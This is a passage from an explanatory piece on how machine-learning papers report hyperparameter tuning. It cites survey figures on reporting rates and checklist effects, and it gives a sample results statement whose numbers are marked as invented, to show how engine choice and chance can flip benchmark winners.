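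The evidence on how often papers report tuning details is old. *Show Your Work* checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference. Of these, 74 per cent gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 14 per cent gave the search method, 10 per cent the number of trials and 8 per cent the search ranges. The survey did not count engine versions, failed trials or values at the edge of a range, and nobody seems to know how often papers report those.

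Checklists may improve reporting. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2018 came with code and data. After the organisers introduced a checklist in 2019, more than 75 per cent did. But published code may still be hard to run. Kapoor and colleagues also describe two journal editors who spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven. Even installing the right software versions was difficult.

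### A sample results statement

A benchmark that followed the protocol could report its results like this (the numbers are invented):

> We fixed the models, data sets, search spaces and analysis before running any trials. We tuned 10 models on 50 data sets with random search and with TPE (Optuna 4.5, default settings), using five searches per engine and 100 trials per search. Nine models completed at least 96 trials in every search. Model C completed a median of 71 because some configurations ran out of memory. On 12 data sets, model D's best learning rate was at the top of its range, so its scores may be too low. Model A had the highest average AUC with both engines. Its lead over model B was 0.006 with random search and 0.002 with TPE, a change of 0.004 (95 per cent interval 0.001 to 0.007). Across all model pairs and data sets, two searches gave different winners in 6.2 per cent of cases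 when they used different engines and 4.1 per cent when they used the same engine. For models A and B, the rates were 31 per cent with different engines and 22 per cent with the same engine. These results apply to the engines, search spaces and budget we tested.

Readers can work out from this statement that about a third of the inversions came from the engine and the rest from chance. Readers choosing between A and B can also see that a single search would often pick the wrong one, whichever engine it used.
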